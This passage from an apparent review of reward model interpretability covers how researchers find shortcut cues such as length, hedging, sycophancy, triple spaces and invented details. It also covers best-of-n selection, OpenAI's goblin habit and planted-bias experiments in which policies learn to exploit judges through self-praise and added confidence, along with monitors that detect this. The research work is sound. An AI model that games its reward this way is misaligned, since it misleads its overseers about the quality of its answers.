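In every model, useful agreement fell by more than harmful agreement. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, useful agreement fell by about 54 percentage points and harmful agreement by 2, and on GSM8K the model became more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. This is the model whose behaviour suggested that it combined the user's opinion with its own ranking. Nulling appears to have broken that combination without making the model independent of the user.

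Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction as signals the model needs. They tested only one probe for agreement, so a better linear edit may exist. But the difficulty isn't surprising, because an edit that removed only harmful agreement would have to depend on whether the user is right, which the reward model is unsure about.

### Low- and high-complexity biases

Based on these results, the researchers class length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases, which nulling largely removes, and agreement and model style as high-complexity biases, which it doesn't. Model style is the tendency to score an answer higher or lower because its wording is typical of a particular language model. To measure it, they computed how much probability each of ten language models assigns to an answer compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the score. The correlations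 averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

Defining the classes only by whether nulling worked would be circular, so the researchers looked for separate evidence. They used iterated nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to tell two groups of hidden states apart, removes the direction it uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. If one direction holds all the linearly readable information, the second classifier should do no better than chance. They measured each classifier's performance by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random member of the first group a higher value than a random member of the second. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The table gives the AUC range across the five reward models.

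| Groups to separate | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short solutions | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position of the correct option | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with right and with wrong suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Hedging fits the theory well, and so does length in most models. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, however, the second classifier still reached 0.77 for length, so that model stores length along more than one direction.

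The evidence for the other class is weaker. The agreement classifier had to separate good agreement from bad, whereas the hedging classifier only had to separate answers with a hedge from answers without one. The comparable task would be to separate agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, which a linear classifier might do easily. The low AUC does help explain why nulling failed, because it suggests that no single direction marks only the harmful agreement. Model style looks much like position in the table. A first classifier detects it moderately well, and removing one direction leaves little of it in four of the five models. The two classes are better understood as a record of which edits have worked so far than as two kinds of representation.

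### Edits to the reward head

Removing a direction from the hidden state has the same effect on the score as removing it from the reward head, because w · (h − (p · h)p) = (w − (w · p)p) · h. In the example, removing (0, 1) from the hidden state is equivalent to changing w from (2, 1) to (2, 0). *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the reward head this way for seven cues, including length, formatting, hedging and sycophancy. Its purpose is to correct reward models, but two of its comparisons also give evidence on whether the cues are separable.

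The first compares two directions for the same cue. One is the direction that a sparse autoencoder, a tool explained in the next section, uses to represent the cue. The other is the covariance C between the hidden state and the autoencoder's measure z of the cue, taken over many ordinary answers. Averaged over five reward models, editing along the autoencoder's direction raised accuracy by only 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points on three test sets where style and quality conflict. Editing along the covariance direction raised it by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

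Plausibly, the direction that represents the cue most cleanly had little to do with the score, and the effective direction was a mixture. C collects everything that tends to accompany the cue in the data, whether style or content. Removing the whole component of w along C sets w′ · C, the edited score's covariance with z, to zero. But a score that has zero correlation with a cue can still rely on it. For example, where longer answers are in fact better, forcing the correlation to zero makes a good reward model penalise length.

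The second comparison quantifies the effect of the overlap. Liu and colleagues limit the strength of each edit so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs falls by no more than two percentage points. For a GRM model with 8 billion parameters, removing the full component raised accuracy on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench by 22.8 points, while the limited edit raised it by 9.2. The full edit presumably lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs by more than two points. Some of that loss may be harmless, because a model that stops using a shortcut also loses the accuracy it gained on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer. The three test sets can't show how much of the loss is harmless, since they contain only cases where the cue misleads, and an edit that simply penalised style would do well on them too.

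The directions also may not represent the concepts they are named after. For one Skywork model, the method selected the sycophancy edit for the Hard pairs of RM-Bench, and accuracy rose by 4.4 points, although those pairs differ in length and Markdown and have no obvious connection to agreement with the user. Nadaf found something similar when measuring how closely directions for six concepts align with w in an older Skywork model. All six alignments were positive, even though those for confidence and hedging should have opposite signs. Agreement had the highest alignment, at 0.34, yet the same model gave sycophantic answers lower scores on average in the two pairs that tested this directly. The directions probably share something that the few example pairs had in common.

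Adding more of each direction to the hidden state raised the score almost linearly. But in all six cases the slope was about 2.9 times the alignment, as the formula r = w · h + b predicts for any direction added to the final hidden state. This kind of intervention confirms that the score depends on the direction. To show that the direction represents hedging, a researcher still has to check that the edit changes the scores of hedged answers but not those of other answers.

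Developers can instead train the model to separate style from content. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the hidden state into two parts and lets the reward head use only one of them. This provides little evidence about how an ordinary reward model arranges its features.

### Which layers produce the preference?

If style and content came from different layers, researchers could separate them by layer. Nadaf divided scores by layer in the older Skywork model and in ArmoRM, which both have 32 layers, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each. Stopping the sum at a given layer and multiplying by w gives the margin up to that layer. In the Skywork model, the margin first reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the layers, whether the pairs were about helpfulness, safety, correctness or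 verbosity. In ArmoRM, this point came between 64 and 78 percent of the way through on average, and it varied much more from pair to pair. The ArmoRM figures are approximate because the model combines 19 reward directions with weights that depend on the prompt, while the library uses the plain average of the directions.

Early layers could matter even when the preference appears late, because they may hold the relevant information in directions orthogonal to w until a later layer converts it. Direct contributions of individual blocks likewise show where points enter the sum, but not which computations those points depend on. The last layer's MLP block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of every 200 pairs, but its contribution may still depend on earlier layers.

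Activation patching tests that dependence. Nadaf ran the model on the preferred answer, replaced one block's output with that block's output for the rejected answer, and measured how much the score changed. Blocks with larger direct contributions did not generally have larger patching effects. Across the 64 blocks, the rank correlation between the two averaged −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for ArmoRM. These averages come from only three pairs per model, because patching every block takes about half an hour per pair. The correlations ranged from −0.445 to −0.067 for Skywork and from −0.282 to 0.125 for ArmoRM. The exact figures therefore mean little, but the results show that direct contributions can be a poor guide to a block's importance.

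A layer's direct contribution and the effect of patching it can differ even when both are measured correctly. Suppose layer 5 detects a hedge and records it in a direction perpendicular to w, and layer 30 uses that record to subtract 4 points. Layer 5 has a direct contribution of zero, but patching it changes the score by 4 points. Or suppose one block adds 3 points, and a later block would add the same 3 points if the first had not. The first block's direct contribution is 3, but patching it doesn't change the score, because the later block adds the 3 points instead. Nadaf attributes the disagreement to this kind of redundancy and to the early layers' influence on all later layers.

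Damage from the patching may also explain part of it. In the Skywork model's helpfulness pair, the final three MLP blocks contributed 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points and had almost no patching effect, while patching the first layer's MLP block changed the score by 30.3 points. That is nearly five times the model's average margin on helpfulness pairs, so the patch must have done more than transfer the preference from one answer to the other. Because the two answers have different words in different places, copying a first-layer output between them gives the later layers a mixture that no real text would produce, and the resulting score may be weak evidence of how the model judges answers.

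Patching between two unrelated answers can't separate style from content, because the answers differ in both. A counterfactual pair with the same number of tokens would work better. For example, "It is probably Paris" and "It is certainly Paris" line up word for word and differ only in the third word, so by patching between them researchers could trace a single cue through the layers.

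## How can cues that nobody suspected be found?

To find cues that nobody has thought to test with a rewrite, researchers split a reward model's hidden states into thousands of small features, or have a language model compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers and suggest what made the difference. These searches have found cues that hardly anyone would have tested, such as triple spaces between words, but they also produce many labels that sound right but fail when tested.

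### Splitting a score into sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to copy a hidden state using a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Its encoder computes an activation zᵢ for each feature. In a common design, it keeps the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as

h ≈ c + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_M f_M,

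where fᵢ is the direction of feature i and c is a constant vector. Nobody chooses the features beforehand, so some may represent cues that nobody suspected.

Putting this sum into the reward head's formula, r = w · h + b, gives

r ≈ constant + z₁(w · f₁) + z₂(w · f₂) + … + z_M(w · f_M).

So each feature's contribution to the reward is its activation times its alignment with the reward head. The constant cancels in the margin between two answers' rewards, as in this invented comparison of answers A and B.

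| Feature | Activation in A | Activation in B | Alignment with reward head | Contribution to A's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Web address | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Closing thanks | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |

The features account for a margin of 1.3. If the real margin is 1.5, the other 0.2 comes from the part of the hidden states that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

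This sum holds only for the final hidden state. When the autoencoder reads an earlier layer, later layers process its features further, so a researcher has to set a feature's activation to zero, run the rest of the network and see how the score changes.

A person or a language model names a feature by reading the texts that activate it most and describing what those texts have in common. This name is a guess, which can be tested by writing new texts with and without the described property and comparing both the feature's activation and the reward model's score.

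One of the earliest applications of autoencoders to a reward model appeared on an online forum in 2024. The researchers trained autoencoders on six layers of a model with about 7 billion parameters and looked for features with a large effect on the score. Several features responded to parts of web addresses, such as "https" and ".com", and lowered the score. An answer with an invented link scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Removing the five strongest of these features did not eliminate that difference, so they explained only part of the penalty. The autoencoder for the latest of the six layers worked worst, which is a drawback because the simple sum needs the final layer.

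A commenter asked whether reading the top-scoring answers and editing them would have revealed the same cues, a comparison the study had not made. The study's author replied that features also reveal accidental changes in an edit, such as losing the final full stop when shortening an answer. That is a good reason to check rewrites with features, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question.

### Building the features into the reward model

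In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) avoid the copying error with SARM, a reward model that computes its score directly from the features. They trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using about a billion tokens of web text. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the hidden state has numbers, which for the larger model means 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at once. They then discarded the upper half of the network, attached a reward head to the features and trained the result on about 80,000 preference pairs. The score is exactly the sum of the feature activations, each multiplied by its weight in the head.

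The encoder stays fixed during this training, but the layers below it keep changing, so a feature may come to respond to different text than before. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o name the features after training, so the names at least describe the finished model.

Feature 58353 has a weight of +0.000801, so an activation of 100 would add 0.08 points. GPT-4o described the feature as technical or analytical content, such as calculations and programming, but two of the three published examples end with the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the third is a remark about reusable code. The feature may respond to boxed answers as much as to calculation, and *reWordBench* showed, by swapping answer formats, that some reward models are sensitive to boxing. Scoring the same calculation with and without the box would help separate the two effects.

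Changing a feature's weight affects only the answers that activate that feature. When the researchers adjusted the weights of safety features, scores shifted as intended on the target dataset and changed little elsewhere. Most of this result follows from the formula, as it did with the concept directions that Nadaf added to hidden states, so it doesn't show that the features are named correctly.

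SARM's features also explain only SARM itself, so a developer worried about an existing reward model would have to train a replacement, which may learn different shortcuts.

### Finding safety features and altering the data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, analyse a reward model that has already been trained. They used models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on about 102,000 safety pairs, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features placed three quarters of the way through the layers. If Aᵢ⁺ is a feature's total activation over all chosen answers and Aᵢ⁻ its total over all rejected ones, its contrast score is

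sᵢ = (Aᵢ⁺ − Aᵢ⁻) / (Aᵢ⁺ + Aᵢ⁻ + C).

The constant C, the average total activation of a feature, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the features with the strongest contrast were to safety, from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 that it rated 5. GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched human ratings for more than 80 percent of a random sample of 500 features.

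A feature's name can be misleading. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature, number 1472, as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. But its contrast score of +0.59 means that it was at least 3.9 times as active in the chosen answers, which should be safer, as in the rejected ones. It probably responds to answers that discuss harm, including those that condemn it.

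To check the 32 features, Shi and colleagues ranked the preference pairs by how much more the chosen answer activated the safe features than the rejected answer did, and how much more the rejected answer activated the unsafe features. They swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the top-ranked pairs and trained new reward models. The table gives these models' accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, with 5 percent of the labels swapped.

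| How the pairs were selected | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| By the reward model's margin | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| By safety features | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping 0.5 percent of the labels, or about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1 percent. The features clearly identify pairs that matter for safety but not for chat. The opposite experiment, removing the 4 percent of pairs ranked lowest, gave weaker results. It raised the smaller model's safety accuracy from 92.3 to 94.2 percent, or 14 more correct answers out of 740, while removing 4 percent at random gave 93.0 percent.

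However, the experiment can't show whether these features represent safe behavior or just the wording typical of safe answers. The pairs that activate them most may have the most obvious refusals, and swapping the labels on those pairs would teach a reward model to score stock refusals lower. Its accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs would then fall, because many of the chosen answers in that benchmark's safety pairs are refusals.

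The filtering also works against anyone looking for shortcuts. Shi and colleagues included GPT-4o's ratings partly to discard features that separate chosen from rejected answers but have nothing to do with safety. Those discarded features would be the best place to look for unsuspected cues. (Researchers have also extracted sparse features from preference datasets themselves, which a later section covers.)

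### Features that miss similar text

Researchers name a feature based on the texts that activate it, so they may not notice similar texts that don't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how often similar texts fail to activate a feature in Gemma 2, an ordinary language model. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 activating examples and wrote 10 similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these 10 texts that activate it.

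Of 1,347 features that were easy to interpret, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, and 23 of at most 0.2. Human judges rated 79 percent of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, so poor texts rarely explained the failures. The other features scored above 0.5, but the test left out rare features and those that needed a long context, and average sensitivity was lower in autoencoders with more features.

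One known reason a feature stays inactive on text it should cover is that a more specific feature covers that text instead. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because algebra has its own feature. If a reward model penalized hedges, its autoencoder might have one feature for hedges in general and another for "I'm not entirely sure". Removing the general feature would leave the penalty for that phrase in place, so a researcher could underestimate the penalty for hedging. Nobody seems to have measured feature sensitivity in a reward model, so we don't know how often this happens there.

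### Complete solutions or good ones?

A feature that reliably separates high-scoring from low-scoring answers may track something other than quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1's hidden states for these solutions and selected the features that best separated the two groups.

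The selected features separated the groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, compared with 0.005 for all 16,384 features together. (Silhouette scores run from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the groups overlap.) Much of the improvement comes from the fact that the features were chosen for how well they separated the groups on these same solutions.

The researchers then tried to separate the groups without any hidden states. A classifier using only word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. Another reached 0.70 using only the solution's length, whether its reasoning section was properly closed, and whether it had a boxed answer. Boxed answers appeared in 99 percent of the high-reward solutions and 69 percent of the low-reward ones. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no feature that clearly separated the groups.

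Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether a solution is complete. The evidence for "mostly" is a little weak. The 0.70 figure has a standard deviation of 0.20 across repeated splits of the data, and the word classifier did almost as well after the researchers deleted the answer-formatting terms, so other differences in vocabulary must matter too. But none of these classifiers checks the reasoning, so a feature that does no better can't be called a reasoning feature.

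The study examines the hidden states of a language model, not a reward model, but the same check would be useful for features like SARM's feature 58353. Before calling a feature "good reasoning", a researcher should check how well length and the presence of a boxed answer predict the same scores.

### Having a language model propose the cues

The other approach needs only the reward model's scores. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) applied it to Skywork-Llama-8B in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. For each of 20 topics, a language model read sampled answers with their scores and proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. Other language models rewrote answers to add or remove each feature. The search favoured features that raised the reward model's score but that Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, rated unfavourably. A language model then wrote variations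 on these features, and the cycle repeated.

The triple spaces came from a question about the assistant's political opinions, where one sampled answer happened to contain a typo. The table shows the successive candidates.

| Candidate | Average change in score | Judge preferred the version with it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
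| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The original guess was wrong, because typing errors lowered the score. A search that tested each guess once and dropped the ones that failed would have missed the spacing cue.

Wang and colleagues ran a final test of 17 candidates on unseen prompts, using rewrites by three language models. Ten had statistically significant effects for both the reward model and the judge. Triple spaces raised scores on many, but not all, conversational topics.

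Searching by topic can also reveal cues that matter only for some prompts. Of seven formatting cues, this reward model favoured only bold text on a broad mix of prompts, but on requests for how-to guides it strongly favoured lists as well. (A list is often the right format for a how-to guide, so that preference may be no shortcut.)

A candidate cue can pass every test and still be labelled too narrowly. For questions about invented events, the search found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses containing a quotation attributed to a named official. The researchers suspected a broader preference and tested made-up details of any kind. These raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred them in only 15.6 percent of comparisons. Correcting only the quotations would have left most of the problem in place.

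*BiasScope* (2026) describes a similar loop for language models used as judges.

### Six mechanisms from fifty pairs

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to propose better mechanisms. The model first learns from explanations that GPT-4o wrote, then proposes several mechanisms for each pair of answers. Each mechanism goes through the two-sided test described earlier, in which adding it should raise a score and removing it should lower one. The model then trains on the results, with the mechanisms that passed as the preferred explanations.

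To look for shortcuts, the researchers ran the method on 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a mechanism only if the reward model's scores went against the human choice on that pair and the mechanism passed both tests. GPT-5.5 then merged and filtered the remaining mechanisms into six. The researchers illustrate these with edits to one sentence, "You can expect around 70% accuracy."

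| Mechanism | Edit |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeats the figure in a second sentence |
| Polished style | Replaces "expect" with "anticipate" and "around" with "approximately" |
| Mirroring the user | Begins by restating the earlier accuracy that the user gave |
| Broader scope | Adds a remark about related measures |
| Assertive wording | Replaces "can" with "should" |
| Quantified uncertainty | Adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" |

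Several of these cues were already suspected. The instructions for GPT-4o's explanations listed possible shortcuts, including unnecessary length, prestige language and confidence, which correspond closely to padding, polished style and assertive wording. The training examples also included data from the five-cue study. By contrast, Wang and colleagues didn't tell their language model that it was looking for biases, so that it wouldn't repeat known ones. Mirroring, broader scope and quantified uncertainty are the more interesting results here. If the last result is confirmed, a precise confidence range can raise a score even though reward models often penalise verbal hedges.

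Keeping only the pairs where the reward model disagreed with people makes sense, since a shortcut should cause some of those disagreements, but it leaves few pairs. If the model agreed with people 70 percent of the time, the six mechanisms would come from 15 pairs, some of which may have unreliable human labels. The filter also misses any shortcut that favoured the answer people chose, as the list rule did throughout the toy dataset.

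### Plausible labels that fail

Most proposed mechanisms fail the two-sided test. Across three reward models, 35 to 38 percent of GPT-4o's proposals passed, compared with 38 to 48 percent for the fully trained explainers. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25 percent would pass.

The failed labels are often good descriptions of the answers. When a judge saw only one of GPT-4o's labels and had to decide which answer fitted it better, the judge picked the higher-scored answer 75 to 79 percent of the time. So a label can correctly describe how two answers differ without identifying the difference that affected the score.

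Passing the test is not conclusive either, because a change of any size in the right direction counts and the test uses the same pair that suggested the mechanism. At a chance rate of 25 percent, about 25 of every hundred false proposals would pass. Merging similar proposals across pairs removes some of these, but a test on new prompts, like the one Wang and colleagues used, is much stronger.

An edit meant to test one cue can also change something else. In one published example, a user asks why cattle can fly, and the cue is answering directly before giving context. The lower-scored of two answers is muddled and suggests that cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the beginning raised its score by 2.7 points, but it also supplied a clear, correct statement that the answer had lacked. In the higher-scored answer, the edit moved the same statement to a later sentence, and the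 score fell by 1.3 points. The second edit gives a better estimate of how directness affects the score, because the answer is correct both before and after the edit.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, look for the cues that text classifiers use by proposing candidates and then testing them. A language model writes each candidate as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, which makes it harder to misread. To pass, a candidate must predict the label in two separate parts of the data, and then editing it out must change the classifier's prediction. For two classifiers trained to recognise whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, 9 of 10 candidates passed for one and 6 for the other, although both had the same training data. None passed for a sentiment classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched the RewardBench 2 pairs for such patterns but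 did not test a reward model, so those results concern only the data.

A cue such as mirroring the user is hard to express in code, so this format works better for cues in wording and formatting than for cues in tone. But code leaves no doubt about whether a text contains the cue.

Wang and colleagues tested their search by planting known biases and checking whether it found them. Running the same test with a sparse autoencoder, and with a person who simply reads the top-scoring answers, would show which of the three methods finds the most biases. That comparison could answer the commenter's question about sparse features.

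## What do answers optimised for reward reveal about the reward model?

A policy optimised for reward learns to write whatever raises its score, so its answers can point to cues that nobody would have thought to test, such as mentions of goblins. But a habit can also spread without raising the score. The answers can also lack a cue that does raise the score, because the policy rarely writes it or because a different cue raises the score more.

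### From a habit to a tested cue

To find which features a reward model relies on, a researcher collects answers to the same prompts before and after optimisation and counts which features became more common, such as a word, a list, a theme or a stock refusal. The researcher then removes each of these features from the optimised answers and scores both versions. Suppose "Great question!" opens 5 percent of answers before optimisation and 40 percent afterwards. If deleting it lowers the score by 0.6 points on average, the reward model relies on it. If the score stays the same, something else made the phrase more common.

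The phrase may, for example, have become more common because better answers tended to contain it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and whose worse ones didn't. Best-of-n selected more answers with the word as n grew, even with outside reward models that had no preference for it. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, selection didn't make it more common. Counting words would have made "AI" look like a cue for those reward models, and only the removal test would have shown that it wasn't.

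### What best-of-n isolates

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, and the policy may generalise from what earned a reward to other situations. Its habits are therefore indirect evidence about the reward model. By contrast, *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that any harm from best-of-n comes entirely from the selection, because the policy's weights don't change. If a feature is more common among the selected answers than among all the samples, it must be associated with higher scores.

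The effect can be large even for a rare feature. Suppose a cue appears in a share p of the policy's answers, and its bonus outweighs every other difference between them. Best-of-n then selects an answer with the cue whenever at least one of the n samples has it, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1 and n = 16, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81, so a cue that appears in 10 percent of answers ends up in 81 percent of the selected answers. The table gives the percentage for other values.

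| Share of samples with the cue | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 15 | 47 |
| 10% | 34 | 81 | 99.9 |
| 30% | 76 | 99.7 | 100 |

These are upper limits, and how far the observed rate falls below them roughly indicates the size of the bonus. If the bonus equals one standard deviation of the other differences in score, and those differences are normally distributed, a cue that appears in 10 percent of samples will appear in about a third of the answers selected by best-of-16. If the cue still appears in 10 percent of the selected answers, it has no overall association with being selected.

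Repeating the selection with larger n also shows when the reward model's score stops tracking the quality of the answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking in this setting as the point beyond which true reward falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Features that continue to become more common in the selected answers past that point are good candidates for shortcuts.

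Best-of-n can only select from answers the policy writes, so it can miss cues that the policy rarely uses. A cue that appears in one answer out of 10,000 would appear in at most 0.16 percent of the answers selected by best-of-16. Reinforcement learning could still make that cue common, because each time it gets a high score, training makes it more likely in later answers. It therefore makes sense to use both methods, as *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* does when it checks whether training moves a policy in the same direction as best-of-n.

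### The goblins in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-known case of a cue discovered through a model's answers. In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

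The numbers didn't seem alarming at the time, but with GPT-5.4 the creatures became even more common. Many of them appeared in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several personality styles that ChatGPT offers. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

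This doesn't yet show that a reward caused the habit, because the Nerdy setting works by instructing the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI accepts that this instruction explains part of the habit. But mentions had been rising from one model release to the next, which suggested that something in training was making them more common.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

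Comparing answers to the same task is sound because the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores cancels out. But an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was meant to reward playfulness. The 76.2 percent is also only the share of datasets that showed a higher score, not a measure of how much higher. OpenAI doesn't report a removal test, such as replacing "a little goblin in the code" with "a little bug in the code" and scoring the answer again. Without such a test, the audit shows that the signal favoured answers with goblins, but not how much the goblins themselves contributed.

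The creatures also appeared in samples where the Nerdy reward never applied. During training, mentions of them rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction as in samples with it. Someone investigating goblins in ordinary chats could therefore have examined the rewards used for those chats and found nothing wrong with them.

OpenAI describes a loop that could spread such a habit. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a particular word. The policy then writes that word more often, and developers reuse its answers as examples for later training. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The search also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

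OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins and other creatures less often. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did without it, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, it would be unclear which change was responsible. Best-of-n sampling with an unchanged policy and the old reward signal would test the signal more cleanly, because nothing from earlier training data could build up between sampling and selection.

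### Planted biases that a policy doesn't exploit

The reward may favour a cue even if optimised answers don't contain it. The clearest evidence comes from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers planted the biases themselves. A language model judged answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. A second judge added 0.5 points to the reward whenever an answer had one chosen feature, so the researchers could track the original score and the bonus separately.

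The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on an instruction-following dataset and on a health dataset, with one planted bias per run. The table shows the training step at which exploitation began, meaning the bonus from the planted bias had started to inflate the reward and the feature it favoured had become common among high-scoring answers. It also shows how often the model could produce the feature when asked, before this training.

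| Rewarded feature | Produced on request (%) | Start, instruction following | Start, health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 100 | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | 98.7 | not exploited | 68 |
| Self-praise | 95 | 478 | 460 |
| A fixed format | 66 | 301 | not exploited |

The bonus was the same size in all eight runs, but the policy never exploited it in two of them. Someone who saw only the health model's answers would have concluded that the judge had no preference for the format. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two features were so rare in those subjects that the policy would have needed much longer training to find them.

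Even where the policy exploited the format, it did so slowly. In the other five runs with exploitation, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percent in the 100 steps after the start. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1 point. This is probably because a small model struggles to write in the required format at all, as the 66 percent suggests. A cue's frequency is therefore a poor measure of the size of its bonus, and a larger policy trained against the same judge might use the format much more.

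The starting times seem to depend on whether the feature came with good answers early on. For the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, the researchers divided the odds of the feature among successful answers by its odds among unsuccessful ones. For self-praise this ratio was just over 0.5 on both datasets, so answers containing self-praise were less likely to succeed, and the policy discovered that bonus last. For the features it discovered within about 120 steps, the ratio was between 0.91 and 1.09. There were only six runs, but the order makes sense because a feature that comes with good answers spreads along with them, giving the policy more chances to earn the bonus.

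The experiment also supports comparing answers from different times. The researchers gave a language model agent the prompts, answers and total scores from each run, without telling it about the bias, and had it compare early answers with late ones. The best version of the agent placed the start of exploitation within 16 steps of its true start in five runs, and 82 steps too late in the slow format run. Simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. A single answer that praises itself may not stand out, but a thousand of them are easy to notice after a stretch of training with hardly any.

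These judges aren't reward models, and a bonus of either 0 or 0.5 is simpler than anything a reward model is likely to learn. But the cues are missing because of the policy, so the same gap should occur with a reward model.

### What happens when one cue loses its bonus

One cue can also hide another. Suppose a policy writes three equally good answers to each prompt, and the reward model gives the padded one a bonus of 1 point, the boastfully confident one 0.8, and the plain one nothing. Best-of-3 selects the padded answer every time, so confidence never seems to matter. If a developer then removes the bonus for padding, the confident answer wins, even though its score hasn't changed.

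Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, and they show something like it in reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to score well on Skywork-Llama-8B, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 204 | 170 |
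| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the policy also became more confident while getting more trivia questions wrong. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty must have caused the change. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, as did how often the policy gave in to users.

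Lamparth and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A length penalty discourages hedges because they take up words, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. But confidence rises by only 0.04, which seems small next to the loss of accuracy. Some of that loss may come from brevity itself, because a small model that writes less may also work out less before it answers. Asking the model for shorter answers without any training would help show how much.

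This outcome looks the same as a successful correction on a fixed test set, because the answers in the test set aren't the ones that the policy will write. The researchers prove that the same correction can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another, even when nothing else changes.

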